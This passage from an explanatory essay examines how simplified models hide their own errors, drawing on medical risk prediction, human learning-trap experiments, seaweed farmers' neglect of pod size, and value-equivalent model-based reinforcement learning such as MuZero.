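### Models that seem more accurate as they do harm

Checking a model's accuracy after doctors start using it would have caught the asthma error, but only after more patients had died. In other cases, the same check can make a harmful model look better. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients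 with fast-growing tumors have a worse outlook, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumors respond best to it.

Suppose the two kinds of tumor are equally common, and these are the chances of surviving six months:

| Tumor | With radiotherapy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |

Survival falls from 50 of every 100 patients when the hospital treats everyone to 40 when it follows the model. But the difference in survival between the two groups grows from 20 to 40 percentage points, so the model distinguishes survivors from non-survivors better, and its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations with treatment effects they considered reasonable, and found harmful policies that raised AUC by more than 0.1.

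AUC can fall because a model is helping patients. If doctors use the model to find high-risk patients and then save them, the deaths it predicted do not happen. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show, for a simple setting with one yes-or-no fact about each patient, that the meaning of a change in AUC depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now.

| Before the model | Patients treated under the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
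|---|---|---|---|
| No one treated | those at high risk | harm | benefit |
| Everyone treated | those at high risk | benefit | harm |
| No one treated | those at low risk | benefit | harm |
| Everyone treated | those at low risk | harm | benefit |

The asthma example belongs in the second row and the radiotherapy example in the fourth. Hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, so the table is more a warning against using AUC alone than a practical test.

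Checking *calibration* has a similar problem. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk of death actually die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for treatment decisions, because its predictions stay right only if using it has not changed patients' risk.

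### Adding the treatment to the model

The most direct remedy is to include the possible treatments in the model and predict each patient's risk under each one. This requires data on similar patients who received different treatments. If every asthma patient in the data went to intensive care, no method can estimate the 25% figure from those data alone.

The 2005 study used data on patients treated at home as well as in hospitals, but its network had no input for where doctors treated them. At the cutoff the researchers examined, doctors following the network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients. Five of those 394 (1.3%) had what the study counted as a dire outcome, such as a severe complication. Doctors actually sent home 280 patients, and five of them (1.8%) had a dire outcome.

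The network seems to do slightly better, but 132 of its 394 patients were treated in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues assumed that these patients would have done just as well at home. If hospital care had prevented dire outcomes in only three more of them, the network's rate of dire outcomes would have been 2.0%, higher than the doctors' rate. The study's estimate that such a model could save about $1.5 billion a year depends on the same assumption. Cooper and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and argue that the assumption is more reasonable for patients with a very low predicted risk. But asthma patients can have a very low predicted risk because hospital care works so well for them.

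Even data on both treatments can mislead if they omit the doctors' reasons for choosing between them. Doctors send home patients who look well, so home treatment will look safer than it is unless the data include everything the doctors noticed. The way patients enter the data can also create false patterns. If doctors admit everyone with asthma or severe pneumonia, many of the asthma patients in the hospital will have mild pneumonia, while all the others will have severe cases. Asthma would then seem to protect patients even if intensive care made no difference.

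Adding more variables does not always help. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Spiegler on people who adjust for the wrong variables when estimating the effects of their actions. How much harm this mistake does depends greatly on whether their own actions produced the data.

### Testing the decision, and reading the model

Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital treatment would answer the question, but Cooper and colleagues rejected this as unethical because some severely ill patients would have to stay at home. In 1997 they suggested randomizing the doctors instead. Only some doctors would have access to the model's predictions, and researchers would compare how many patients each group sent home and how those patients did.

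This tests the effect of using the model, which is what the hospital needs to know. The 2005 study cites a controlled trial of this general kind with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a model's predictions reduced hospital resource use without harming patients. But such a result depends on how doctors respond to the predictions. If they ignore the model whenever it recommends sending an asthma patient home, the trial may show no harm, but the error will still affect decisions at a hospital that follows the model automatically.

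Caruana and colleagues propose making accurate models that experts can read. Their model graphs how much each medical finding, and some pairs of findings, raise or lower the risk, then adds up the effects. On the hospital data from the 1997 study, it had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It associated asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. The researchers suspect that patients with the latter two, like those with asthma, received earlier or more intensive care. No one had recognized the latter two patterns in the original project, so the team had good reason to worry about what else the neural network might have learned.

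An expert can delete or redraw a misleading graph, but needs outside knowledge to do so correctly. Suppose one in ten patients in the invented hospital has asthma. Ignoring asthma would give everyone a predicted risk of 9.5%. Asthma patients would no longer look safest, but their predicted risk would still be far below the 25% they face without intensive care. Retraining without the asthma variable could also shift part of the error to a related variable, such as wheezing. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a variable can change the graphs of correlated variables.

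Many patterns are also harder to judge than the one for asthma. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death rises suddenly at about age 67 and again at about 86. The first jump might reflect changes in activity or health insurance after retirement. The second might be an artifact of the model, or doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. If they do, the predicted risk for these patients partly reflects the treatment they received, and an expert looking at the graph cannot tell how much.

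## Simplifications that hide the evidence against them

The pneumonia researchers caught the asthma error because it appeared in one of their models as a rule that people could read and question. An agent working alone usually has to discover such errors from its own results, and a coarse model can make this difficult. The agent may avoid the cases its model gets wrong, or meet them without recording the detail that would explain the errors. It may also keep an old model because changing to a better one takes effort.

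### Learning traps

A *learning trap* is a false belief that lasts because it makes the agent avoid the experience that would correct it. In *Discussion of "Limits of Learning"*, Bordalo (2025) describes a simple task that can produce one. Someone repeatedly decides whether to open packages that differ in color and shape. Opening a blue square loses 1, opening any other package earns 1, and leaving a package closed earns 0. Suppose every package is blue or red and square or round, and the four combinations are equally common.

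| Package | Payoff if opened | Correct rule | "Blue is bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | −1 | avoid | avoid |
| Blue circle | +1 | open | avoid |
| Red square | +1 | open | open |
| Red circle | +1 | open | open |
| Earnings per 100 packages | | 75 | 50 |

A learner who opens a blue square early and loses may blame its color. They then avoid everything blue and earn 50 per 100 packages instead of 75. Nothing they see afterwards contradicts the belief, because every package they open pays 1, as they expect, and they never open the blue circles that would correct them. The opposite mistake doesn't last in the same way, since a learner who thinks all packages are good will keep opening blue squares and losing.

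A blue package picked at random is as likely to earn 1 as to lose 1, so testing the belief would lose nothing on average. But a learner who is sure that blue is bad sees a test as a certain loss.

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, found that people readily adopt simplifications that hide the evidence against them. Participants played beekeepers who could harvest honey from cartoon bees or avoid them. The bees varied in four features, such as body pattern (stripes or spots) and number of legs (two or six). Harvesting from a friendly bee earned 1 point, and harvesting from a dangerous one lost 3. The dangerous bees, a quarter of the total, were those with a particular combination of two features. Some participants got feedback only on the bees they harvested from, while others also learned whether the bees they avoided were dangerous.

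In *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024), most people who got feedback on every bee learned a rule that used two features. Only about 20% of those who didn't get feedback on every bee learned it, and about 45% settled on a rule that used one feature. For every 16 bees, the two-feature rule earns 12 points and the one-feature rule earns 8.

Effort alone is unlikely to explain why so few people used both features without full feedback, because most people used both when they had it. The one-feature rule could still be a sensible simplification. If blue squares lose 3 instead of 1, blue packages lose 1 on average, so a learner who correctly averages over shape will also avoid everything blue. This would be the right choice for someone who finds that gaining 0.25 points per item isn't worth the effort of tracking a second feature.

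### Attention and early experience

In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) used simulations to show how selective attention can produce the trap. Their simulated learner shifted its attention towards features that helped it predict results. It learned quickly when it got feedback on every item, but it kept avoiding some good items when it got feedback only on those it chose. This bias disappeared if the learner could not shift its attention between features, or if it got the same amount of feedback but on items selected at random. Selective attention was therefore harmful only when the learner's choices determined which items it got feedback on.

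Their experiment with 101 people gave less clear results. In a final test, people who had received full feedback chose correctly 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for those who had seen only the results of their own choices. But the full-feedback group did not earn significantly more, partly because a few people in it harvested from nearly every bee. The people with limited feedback harvested more than the others at first, apparently to gain information, but by the end they were harvesting from fewer of the good bees.

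In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) tested whether early experience makes the trap more likely. They gave 456 people a similar task with three features and controlled the order of the first 24 bees. In terms of the package example, people in the misleading order saw red circles, red squares and blue squares, but no blue circles until the 19th trial, so color alone predicted every result until then. In the helpful order, people saw all three good kinds before the first bad one. The table shows which rules people used in the final test.

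| Order of early items | One-feature rule, full feedback | One-feature rule, chosen items only | Two-feature rule, chosen items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5% | 21% | 48% |
| Misleading | 8% | 43% | 40% |
| Helpful | 4% | 29% | 54% |

When people got feedback only on the items they chose, the misleading order doubled the share who ended up in the trap. The helpful order did not reliably protect people from it. In a replication with more abstract pictures, the helpful order reduced use of the one-feature rule but did not help more people find the correct rule.

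Liu and colleagues also estimated attention by fitting a learning model to each person's choices. They measured bias as the difference between the weights on the two relevant features, divided by the sum of all three weights. Bias was highest among people who had both the misleading order and limited feedback. This evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred attention from the same choices they used to identify the one-feature rule. Someone who acts on color alone will appear to ignore shape even if they looked at it.

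An earlier analysis of some of the same data, *Examining the Relationship Between Selective Attention and the Formation of Learning Traps* (2024), found that people who ended up using one feature already behaved differently from the others within the first 32 choices. It also describes more direct evidence from a 2023 eye-tracking study by Blanco, Turner and Sloutsky, in which children spread their attention over more features than adults did and were less likely to fall into a trap.

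Children also seem to explore more than adults. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, gave a similar task to adults and children aged four and five. The children tried more items at first and fell into the trap less often. In later experiments, the pattern could reverse when each group saw the kind of evidence the other had gathered. This suggests that the adults struggled mainly because of the evidence they collected, not because they were unable to learn the rule. However, Hayes, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, point out that participants in these later experiments also received explicit hints about the rule.

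### The same mistake with visible consequences

In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) reversed the payoffs in the bee task. Three quarters of the bees now lost 1 point, and only those with the special combination of features earned 3. Each rule earned as much as before, but the one-feature rule now made a different kind of mistake.

| For every 16 bees | Mostly good bees | Mostly bad bees |
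|---|---|---|
| Two-feature rule earns | 12 | 12 |
| One-feature rule earns | 8 | 8 |
| Mistakes with the one-feature rule | avoids 4 good bees | harvests from 4 bad bees |
| Feedback on those mistakes | none | every time |

People who got feedback only on chosen bees fell into the trap much less often when most bees were bad. Li and colleagues suggest that frequent losses make people pay more attention. But the reversal also exposes the mistake to the learner, without changing the decision loss. Someone using one feature now loses a point on half the bees they choose, so they have a reason to look for a second feature.

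Seeing the mistake didn't always lead people to the right rule. In a second experiment, 27% of people learned the two-feature rule when most bees were bad. When most were good, 17% of people without advance information learned it, compared with 28% of those who knew how common good bees were. The reversal in that experiment mainly stopped people from settling on the one-feature rule.

### Evidence the agent sees but does not record

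Suppose a learner opens every package but records only its color and reward. In their record, blue packages earn 1 half the time and lose 1 the other half. This looks like chance, and another thousand packages would only make the average more precise. The learner has seen all the evidence they need, but they can't find the pattern because they didn't record shape.

*Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) describes a similar problem among seaweed farmers in Indonesia. The farmers cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods, tie them to lines in the water, and harvest them five or six weeks later. They had been growing seaweed for 18 years on average, but 86% of the 489 surveyed could not say how large their pods usually were, and 87% would not guess the best size. Only 1% or 2% could not answer the same questions about the distance between lines.

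The economic model behind the study explains how experienced farmers could miss something important. Many inputs might affect the yield, and paying attention to each one takes effort. The farmer starts with a belief about how likely each input is to matter, and attends only to those that seem worth the effort. If the farmer ignores pod size, the pods will vary in size more or less at random. That variation could show whether size affects yield, but the farmer can't learn from it because someone who ignores pod size doesn't remember which size went where.

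Suppose attending to pod size takes a farmer effort worth 2 per season. The farmer thinks there is a 1% chance that size matters, in which case choosing the best size would gain 100. The expected gain is only 1, so the farmer ignores size. If size does matter, the farmer gives up a net 98 every season, and the belief stays at 1% because the farmer has no record that could change it.

This loss can be far greater than the effort saved. Theories of rational inattention usually assume that agents know what is worth attending to, so what they lose by ignoring something never exceeds the effort of attending to it. Hanna and colleagues drop that assumption, and the loss then has no upper limit. The farmer who has averaged out pod size may know the average yield accurately but can't work out which size would do better.

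The more inputs there are, the more likely a farmer is to miss one that matters. Suppose each input has a 50% chance of mattering, and the farmer recognizes the importance of 90% of those that do. The chance of overlooking at least one that matters is 23% with five inputs and 64% with 20. Some inputs are harder to keep track of than others. At harvest, a farmer can still see how far apart the pods are, but not their original size, because they have grown.

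### What changed the farmers' practice

To find out whether pod size mattered, the researchers ran trials on plots belonging to 117 of the farmers. Sixty-five of these farmers cut pods as usual, and the team sorted the pods into small, medium and large and planted each size on separate lines. For the other 52, the team planted pods of set weights covering a wider range, and also compared two distances between pods. The farmers saw or helped with the planting, weighing and recording, so they had access to all the raw data.

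| Change | Median estimated gain in income |
|---|---|
| From the farmer's average size to the best of the usual sizes | 7% |
| From the worst to the best of the usual sizes | 23% |
| From the farmer's average size to the best in the wider range | 38% |

By contrast, the farmers did notice the distance between pods, and they seemed to be choosing it well. For 80% of them, the better of the two distances was 15 cm, which most already used.

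The researchers then checked whether farmers changed their methods, first after the trial and again after receiving a summary. The summary was a simple table showing how each method had done on the farmer's own plot, and a team member explained which pod size had earned the most. The table below compares farmers in the trial with a control group.

| Change relative to the control group | After the trial | After the summary |
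|---|---|---|
| Farmers who said they had changed a technique | +7 percentage points | +16 percentage points |
| Measured pod size | −2 g | +7 g |

Neither change was statistically significant after the trial alone. Hanna and colleagues argue that the raw data were much like what the farmers had been producing for years. The summary compared yields by size, which a farmer who doesn't think size matters has no reason to do, however many pods they watch someone weigh.

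The evidence for the summary's effect is suggestive but not strong. The 7 g increase was significant only at the 10% level and was not significant in a stricter analysis, although the difference between the two stages was significant in both analyses. Pod sizes fell in both groups after the first survey, so the trial farmers ended up with larger pods only relative to the control group. Average size is also a crude measure of success, because the team advised some farmers to use smaller pods.

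Every farmer who received a summary had also taken part in a trial, and the summary came with a personal explanation and a recommendation, so it is hard to separate the effect of the summary itself from the effect of the advice. In the first survey, though, only about 10% of farmers said they would change their methods on the advice of the government or a charity, while about 40% said they would do so because of results from other plots. The researchers also did not measure later income. They predicted the income gains from the trial, assuming that prices would stay the same. Picking the best of several noisy averages also tends to exaggerate the gain.

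The survey has its own weakness, because a farmer who can't give a weight in grams may still judge size by hand. But if the farmers controlled size this way, their pods should have been fairly uniform. In the group that cut pods as usual, each farmer's sizes differed by 39 g on average, about a third of the typical weight. Difficulty with arithmetic is also unlikely to explain their answers, since they did well on distance.

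Feedback may not correct a simplification even when people know about the variable it leaves out. Bordalo describes an experiment by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel in which participants learned how common a disease was and how accurate a test for it was. They then saw test results, predicted who had the disease, and found out whether they were right. For up to 200 rounds, they continued to neglect how common the disease was. People who were not given the statistics formed more accurate beliefs, possibly because they paid more attention to the feedback.

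### Keeping an old construal

People may also keep a simplification after the task has changed. In *functional fixedness*, for example, someone who thinks of a box as a container doesn't consider using it as a shelf. Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational simplification and rigidity in human planning*, propose that this happens because people avoid both the effort of representing details and the effort of switching from one way of representing a problem to another.

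In two preregistered online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, participants moved through mazes whose obstacles they could think of simply as blocks, or in more detail as blocks with notches. When they didn't need to go through a notch, people tended to ignore the notches, which made planning simpler. But they went on ignoring them when a notch offered a better route. A version of value-guided construal that included a penalty for switching explained their good and poor choices and their reaction times.

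An invented example shows when this rigidity is sensible. Suppose a route through a notch saves 3 steps per maze, thinking about notches takes effort worth 1 step per maze, and switching to the more detailed construal takes a one-time effort worth 5 steps. For a single maze, switching loses 3 steps overall (3 − 1 − 5 = −3). Over ten mazes, it gains 15 (10 × (3 − 1) − 5 = 15). Someone who considers each maze separately will never switch and will miss that gain, although every decision looks reasonable.

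A planner who keeps the old construal also gets little sign that anything is wrong. The familiar route still reaches the goal, and if they ignore notches, they can't see how much shorter the other route would be. Earlier avoidance can make this worse. Liu and colleagues note that people in a learning trap often fail to notice when rewards change.

As with other resource-rational explanations, researchers could adjust the assumed effort to fit what people did, but the reaction times give a second measure of effort. In Bordalo's alternative account, people recognize a problem as a familiar type and attend to whatever mattered in the past. Someone who was once poor may keep focusing on prices after they no longer need to. If this is right, people may keep an old construal because they think it still fits, even when switching would be easy.

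### Comparing the remedies

The right remedy depends on why the error lasts. A learner who avoids everything blue has no data on blue circles, so a summary of past results would not show how rewarding they are. The seaweed farmers already had results for every pod size they used, so more feedback of the same kind did little to correct their error.

| Remedy | What it can correct | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
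| Feedback on options not taken | avoidance | tested in several experiments |
| Occasional exploration | avoidance | inferred, with support from simulations |
| Seeing another person's choices | avoidance | tested, helps some people |
| Summaries by omitted variable | failure to record | tested in one field trial |
| Scheduled reconsideration | an outdated construal | inferred |

*Feedback on options not taken* has the strongest support. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, it kept the share of people in the trap at 8% or lower, even with the misleading order. But this feedback is often unavailable. For example, an employer rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have done.

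*Occasional exploration* can supply some of the missing feedback. Suppose blue squares lose 3 points, and a learner who avoids blue still opens one in 20 blue packages. On average, they will find a blue circle after about 80 packages, at a net loss of 2 points. If they then work out the correct rule, they will make up the loss within about eight more packages. In simulations by Rich and Gureckis, feedback on randomly selected items prevented the trap, which supports the general idea. But people may dismiss one good result as luck, and exploration is much riskier when a mistake could be fatal.

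More practice doesn't seem to help trapped people if their behavior stays the same. In two experiments by Budiono and colleagues, none of the 19 trapped people in each control group found the correct rule during a second round of learning. Other trapped participants watched the choices of a computer-controlled partner who used the correct rule, without seeing the results. About a third of them escaped the trap, and 80% did when they could also read the partner's rule. A partner who used a different one-feature rule helped much less, although that partner also chose bees that the participant was wrongly avoiding.

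Hayes and colleagues similarly found that nearly 40% of people trapped by a false belief escaped it after watching someone use the correct rule, while 93% of those who watched someone with the same false belief kept it. People who already knew the correct rule did not abandon it after watching someone use a worse one.

*Summaries by omitted variable* require someone to suspect the right variable and record it. The farmers could not have made the summary from memory, because they had not kept track of pod sizes. An agent can prepare for such summaries by recording some details that its current model doesn't use. A table of results by color and shape would also help the learner who avoids blue, because the empty cell for blue circles would show that the belief about them was untested.

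*Scheduled reconsideration* means reviewing the model at set intervals, whether or not anything seems wrong. How often this is worthwhile depends on how quickly the task changes. Suppose a review costs 5, an outdated model loses 2 per task, and there is a 1% chance of a relevant change at each task. If every review detects any change, reviewing every n tasks costs about

5/n + 0.01 × 2 × n/2

per task, which is lowest when n is about 22. An agent that reviewed its model before every task would spend 5 each time, and one that never did so would eventually lose 2 on every task.

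The maze studies suggest why a schedule might help, since a planner who sees no reason to switch would no longer decide when to reconsider, but they did not test one. Checklists provide some related evidence, because they make people consider items they might otherwise think unimportant. Hanna and colleagues cite a study of eight hospitals in which deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after surgeons began using a 19-item safety checklist. They suggest that the checklist may have drawn attention to neglected details, such as whether everyone on the team had been introduced. It may also just have reminded surgeons of steps they already knew were important.

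## Planning with learned models that keep only what predicts reward

Designers of AI agents sometimes leave details out of a model on purpose. A *model-based* agent learns to predict what its actions will do, so it can try out plans in the model before acting. Many such agents learn to predict their next observation, such as every pixel of the next camera image, and much of the learning effort can go into details that never affect their success. Others learn to predict only reward and the quantities that help them plan for it.

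### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when a model that is wrong about the world is still right for planning. Many planning methods estimate the value of a state s by repeatedly looking one step ahead:

T(s) = E[r(s, a) + g · v(s′)]

In each state, the policy chooses an action, and the model predicts the reward r and the next state s′. The expected value of that choice is E[r + g v(s′)], where v gives each next state a value, g is the discount, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. A model is *value-equivalent* to the real environment, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if it gives the same expected value as the environment for every state and for every policy and function in the set.

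Suppose a delivery robot goes through a door and ends up in room A or room B with equal probability. Room A is worth 10 and room B is worth 2, so the door is worth 6 on average, ignoring discounting. A model that always predicts room C, which is worth 6, is always wrong about where the robot ends up but gives the right value. If the robot also has to plan with a second value function, under which rooms A, B and C are worth 0, 8 and 0, the model is no longer equivalent, because it gives 0 when the true average is 4.

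Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or value functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. If a model has to be right for every policy and value function, only the true model remains. A small model can therefore be enough for a limited purpose, though *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that it would be inadequate for simulating the environment in general.

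The usual way to fit a model is to maximize the probability of the observed transitions. This can miss a value-equivalent model even when the agent has the capacity to represent one, because it ignores how the agent will use the model. Grimm and colleagues compared this method with fitting for value equivalence, using the same data for both and limiting the size of the models. Planning with value-equivalent models earned more reward in most comparisons, especially when the size limit was tight. But the reward never changed, so the experiments don't show how well either kind of model works for a new goal.

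*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the definition by requiring only that the model give the right long-run value for each policy in a chosen set, much like one of the tests for merging states. If the set includes every policy that always takes the same action in the same state, the model's best policy is also best in the real environment. If even one such policy is missing, the guarantee can fail, because that policy might be the only optimal one.

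### How MuZero learns its model

The game-playing agent MuZero is the best-known example of this approach. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe a model with three parts:

1. A representation network turns recent observations into a *hidden state*, which is a set of numbers.
2. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
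3. A prediction network takes a hidden state and estimates its value and which actions are promising.

To choose a move, MuZero searches through possible sequences of actions using only these hidden states. To train the model, it takes a recorded stretch of play, encodes the first observation, and feeds in the next five actions that it actually took. It then adds up the errors in its predictions:

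loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error), summed over the starting position and the next five steps

MuZero's training loss also includes a small penalty for large network weights. The target reward is the one MuZero received, and the target policy comes from its own search. In board games, the target value is the final result. In Atari video games, it is the reward over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the reward after that.

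MuZero's loss does not require the hidden state to match the real state or to contain enough information to redraw the screen. If the background color doesn't help predict reward, value or policy, the loss does not penalize MuZero for discarding it.

MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, although AlphaZero was given the rules and MuZero learned its own model. It also beat the previous best agent on 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go, its model remained useful in searches about 100 times longer than those used in training. In Atari, longer searches helped only slightly, and the benefit leveled off at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari models may have been less accurate.

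### Choosing how much of the environment to learn

MuZero's designers fix the size of its networks but don't calculate how much the agent should learn about its environment. In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) propose a way to calculate this with *rate-distortion theory*, the branch of information theory that studies how much a message can be compressed for a given loss of accuracy. The message is the true environment, and the compressed version is a simpler MDP that the agent tries to learn instead.

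In the simpler of the two versions, *distortion* is the square of the largest error in the optimal action values, and *rate* is how much information the compressed model contains about the real environment. The designer can set a limit D on distortion and look for the model with the lowest rate, or set a limit R on rate (the agent's capacity) and look for the model with the least distortion.

The agent starts with probabilities for which environment it might be in. In each episode it then follows four steps:

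1. It works out the compression that needs the least information while keeping the expected distortion within D.
2. It draws one plausible environment at random from its current beliefs.
3. It compresses that environment and finds the best policy for the result.
4. It follows this policy in the real environment and updates its beliefs.

Posterior sampling, an established method, samples an environment from the agent's current beliefs and plans for it without compressing it first. As a result, the agent keeps trying to learn details that hardly affect reward.

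The guarantee concerns *regret*, the total reward the agent can expect to lose compared with the best policy. Over K episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1,

regret ≤ √(G · K · R(D)) + 2K(H + 1)√D

R(D) is the least information needed to keep distortion within D. G is an upper limit on the ratio of the squared regret in an episode to the information the agent gains from that episode. The first term is the loss while learning the compressed model, and it grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The second term is the loss from using a simplified model, and it recurs in every episode. For an agent with a fixed capacity R, R replaces R(D), and D becomes the least distortion possible within that capacity.

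In an invented example, each episode has ten steps and G is 100. Learning the exact environment takes 200 units of information, while a compressed version with D = 0.0001 takes 50. The table shows the limit on the average loss per episode, out of a possible 10.

| Episodes | Compressed model | Exact model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 4.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.93 | 1.41 |
| 100,000 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

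The compressed model has the better guarantee until the agent has learned from about 100,000 episodes. Coarse models have a similar advantage when an agent has little data.

Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate the idea with a task made up of many subtasks, the nth of which pays at most 1/n. They suggest an agent could learn the first few and ignore the rest. But the small rewards can add up. If there are 1,000 subtasks and all pay their maximum, the first ten provide only 39% of the total. If the maximum instead halved from each subtask to the next, the first ten would provide 99.9%, and ignoring the rest would be reasonable.

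### How far this is from a practical algorithm

The guarantee assumes that G exists, meaning that a single limit holds for every episode. Arumugam and Van Roy leave proving this to future work. The guarantee also holds only on average over the agent's initial beliefs, so it offers little protection if those beliefs are badly wrong.

The paper names three steps that make the method hard to use on complex tasks: representing the agent's uncertainty about the whole environment, computing the best compression, and finding the best policy for each compressed environment. It reports no experiments.

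The method also saves less memory and computation than it seems to. The compressed model has the same states as the original, so planning with it isn't necessarily faster. The agent keeps its beliefs about the full environment so that it can choose a new compression each time. The agent's capacity limit applies to the information in the model it is trying to learn, not to the memory and computing power it needs to run the algorithm. Arumugam and Van Roy sketch a version that also merges states, but they conjecture its guarantee rather than prove it.

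A related algorithm does work on very simple problems. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, tested it on a choice between three options whose average rewards the agent believed to be about −1, 0 and 1. When the penalty for using information was small, the agent tried all three, choosing each with roughly the probability it assigned to that option being the best. With a moderate penalty, it concentrated on the third. With a very large penalty, it chose at random.

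The random choices probably mean that the calculation stopped too early. Always choosing the third option requires no information about which environment the agent has drawn, and it yields more reward than choosing at random. It should therefore remain the best rule however large the penalty on information becomes.

### When the reward changes

Suppose the delivery robot can take a short route worth 12 or a long one worth 8. On 30% of days a vase stands on the short route, and the robot breaks it if it goes that way. Breaking the vase doesn't slow the robot or affect its reward, so a value-equivalent model can leave out vases and still give both routes their correct values.

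The owner then starts deducting 50 for each broken vase, so the short route is now worth 12 − 0.3 × 50 = −3 on average.

| Robot's model | Route | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Includes vases | short, unless a vase is there | 10.8 |
| Averages out the new penalty | always long | 8 |
| Has not changed | always short | −3 |

The old model was perfect for the old reward, but planning with it now loses 13.8 per delivery. Telling the robot about the penalty doesn't help, because its model has no state in which a vase is broken. The robot can retrain on the new reward, but it may have to break more vases to get the data.

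A model can also include vases and still be wrong about them. Grimm and colleagues show that if a feature never affects the value of any policy, a properly value-equivalent model can make any prediction about how that feature changes. The robot's model might predict, for example, that broken vases repair themselves. The owner could express the new goal in this model, but the robot's plans would be no better.

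The robot could avoid this without modeling everything by also learning to predict how many vases each route will break. This is enough because a policy's value under a combined reward is the sum of its values under each part. The robot could then plan for any penalty w by comparing 12 − 0.3w with 8, and would switch to the long route when w exceeds about 13.3. To keep using the short route on days without a vase, it would also need separate predictions for days with and without one.

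This remedy requires designers to anticipate which outcomes might matter. Dai and colleagues' planner had the same limitation when it discarded the concept "next to".

### When the reward stays the same but the plan is new

A value-focused model can also fail without any change in the reward. If the robot has always used the main corridor, its model may be badly wrong about a route through the loading dock. The model can represent the goal, but the robot has too little experience of that route to predict how well it would work.

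*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in MuZero. The researchers trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions produced.

The models were accurate over one or two steps, but their errors grew over longer sequences, even when the agents followed their usual policy. The errors were also larger for sequences an agent was unlikely to choose. In the two control tasks, models from early in training gave poor value estimates for the better policies the same agents learned later. This limits how much planning can improve an agent, because the model may not assign a higher value to a better policy.

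To measure what the model contributed, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search and estimated values by playing out random moves in the model. They also ran a version without the policy network, which normally steers the search towards familiar actions. This unguided search failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout, but had some success at balancing the pole. Search worked much better with the true model than with the learned one.

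The policy network therefore seems both to save time and to keep the search close to what the agent usually does, where the model is most accurate. This may help explain why MuZero plays so well with a model that is only roughly value-equivalent. In normal use, MuZero's search with both networks scored well above its policy network alone in all three tasks, but the value network may have provided much of that gain.

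The study covers only three deterministic tasks and the original MuZero. Some later versions also train the model's predicted hidden states to match the ones it computes from real observations, which might reduce the errors.

### What reconstruction can add

He et al. suggest that models trained to reconstruct observations may generalize better from limited data, because each observation gives them much more to learn from than a single reward does. They leave this comparison to future work.

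Reconstruction has a clearer advantage when the reward changes. If the robot's model can predict an image of a broken vase, the owner can attach a penalty to that image, and the robot can replan its routes without collecting new data on how vases break.

But a model trained to reconstruct images may still leave out the vase. Suppose the robot's camera image has 9,216 pixels, of which a television takes up 2,304 and the vase 20. If the loss counts every pixel equally and the errors are similar in size across pixels, cutting the television's error by 1% reduces the loss slightly more than predicting the vase perfectly. A model with little capacity may therefore learn to predict the television in detail without representing the vase at all. A value-focused model can ignore the television, and will keep the vase if it affects reward.

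### Modeling only useful actions

A planner can also save effort by leaving out actions. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) studies *partial world models*, which predict the results of only *affordances*, the actions likely to achieve what the agent intends. For example, a robot arm can usually pick up a block with nothing on top of it, so its model should cover that action, but the model can leave out picking up a block from under a stack.

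Their first theorem concerns agents that can reliably complete sequences of up to n steps, where each step is an action, an immediate outcome or a goal to reach. Such an agent's policy must contain enough information to recover the approximate probabilities of its useful actions' outcomes. If the agent's chance of success is usually within 0.1 of the best possible, the characteristic error in these probabilities is about 0.11 for n = 25 and 0.055 for n = 100.

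The proof applies to any agent that meets its conditions, whether or not it uses a language model. It shows that a competent agent must have at least a partial model of the world, but not that a partial model is enough. The result also fits the theory of value equivalence. Each goal acts as another reward function, so an agent that can achieve many different goals must model more of the world accurately than one that pursues a single reward.

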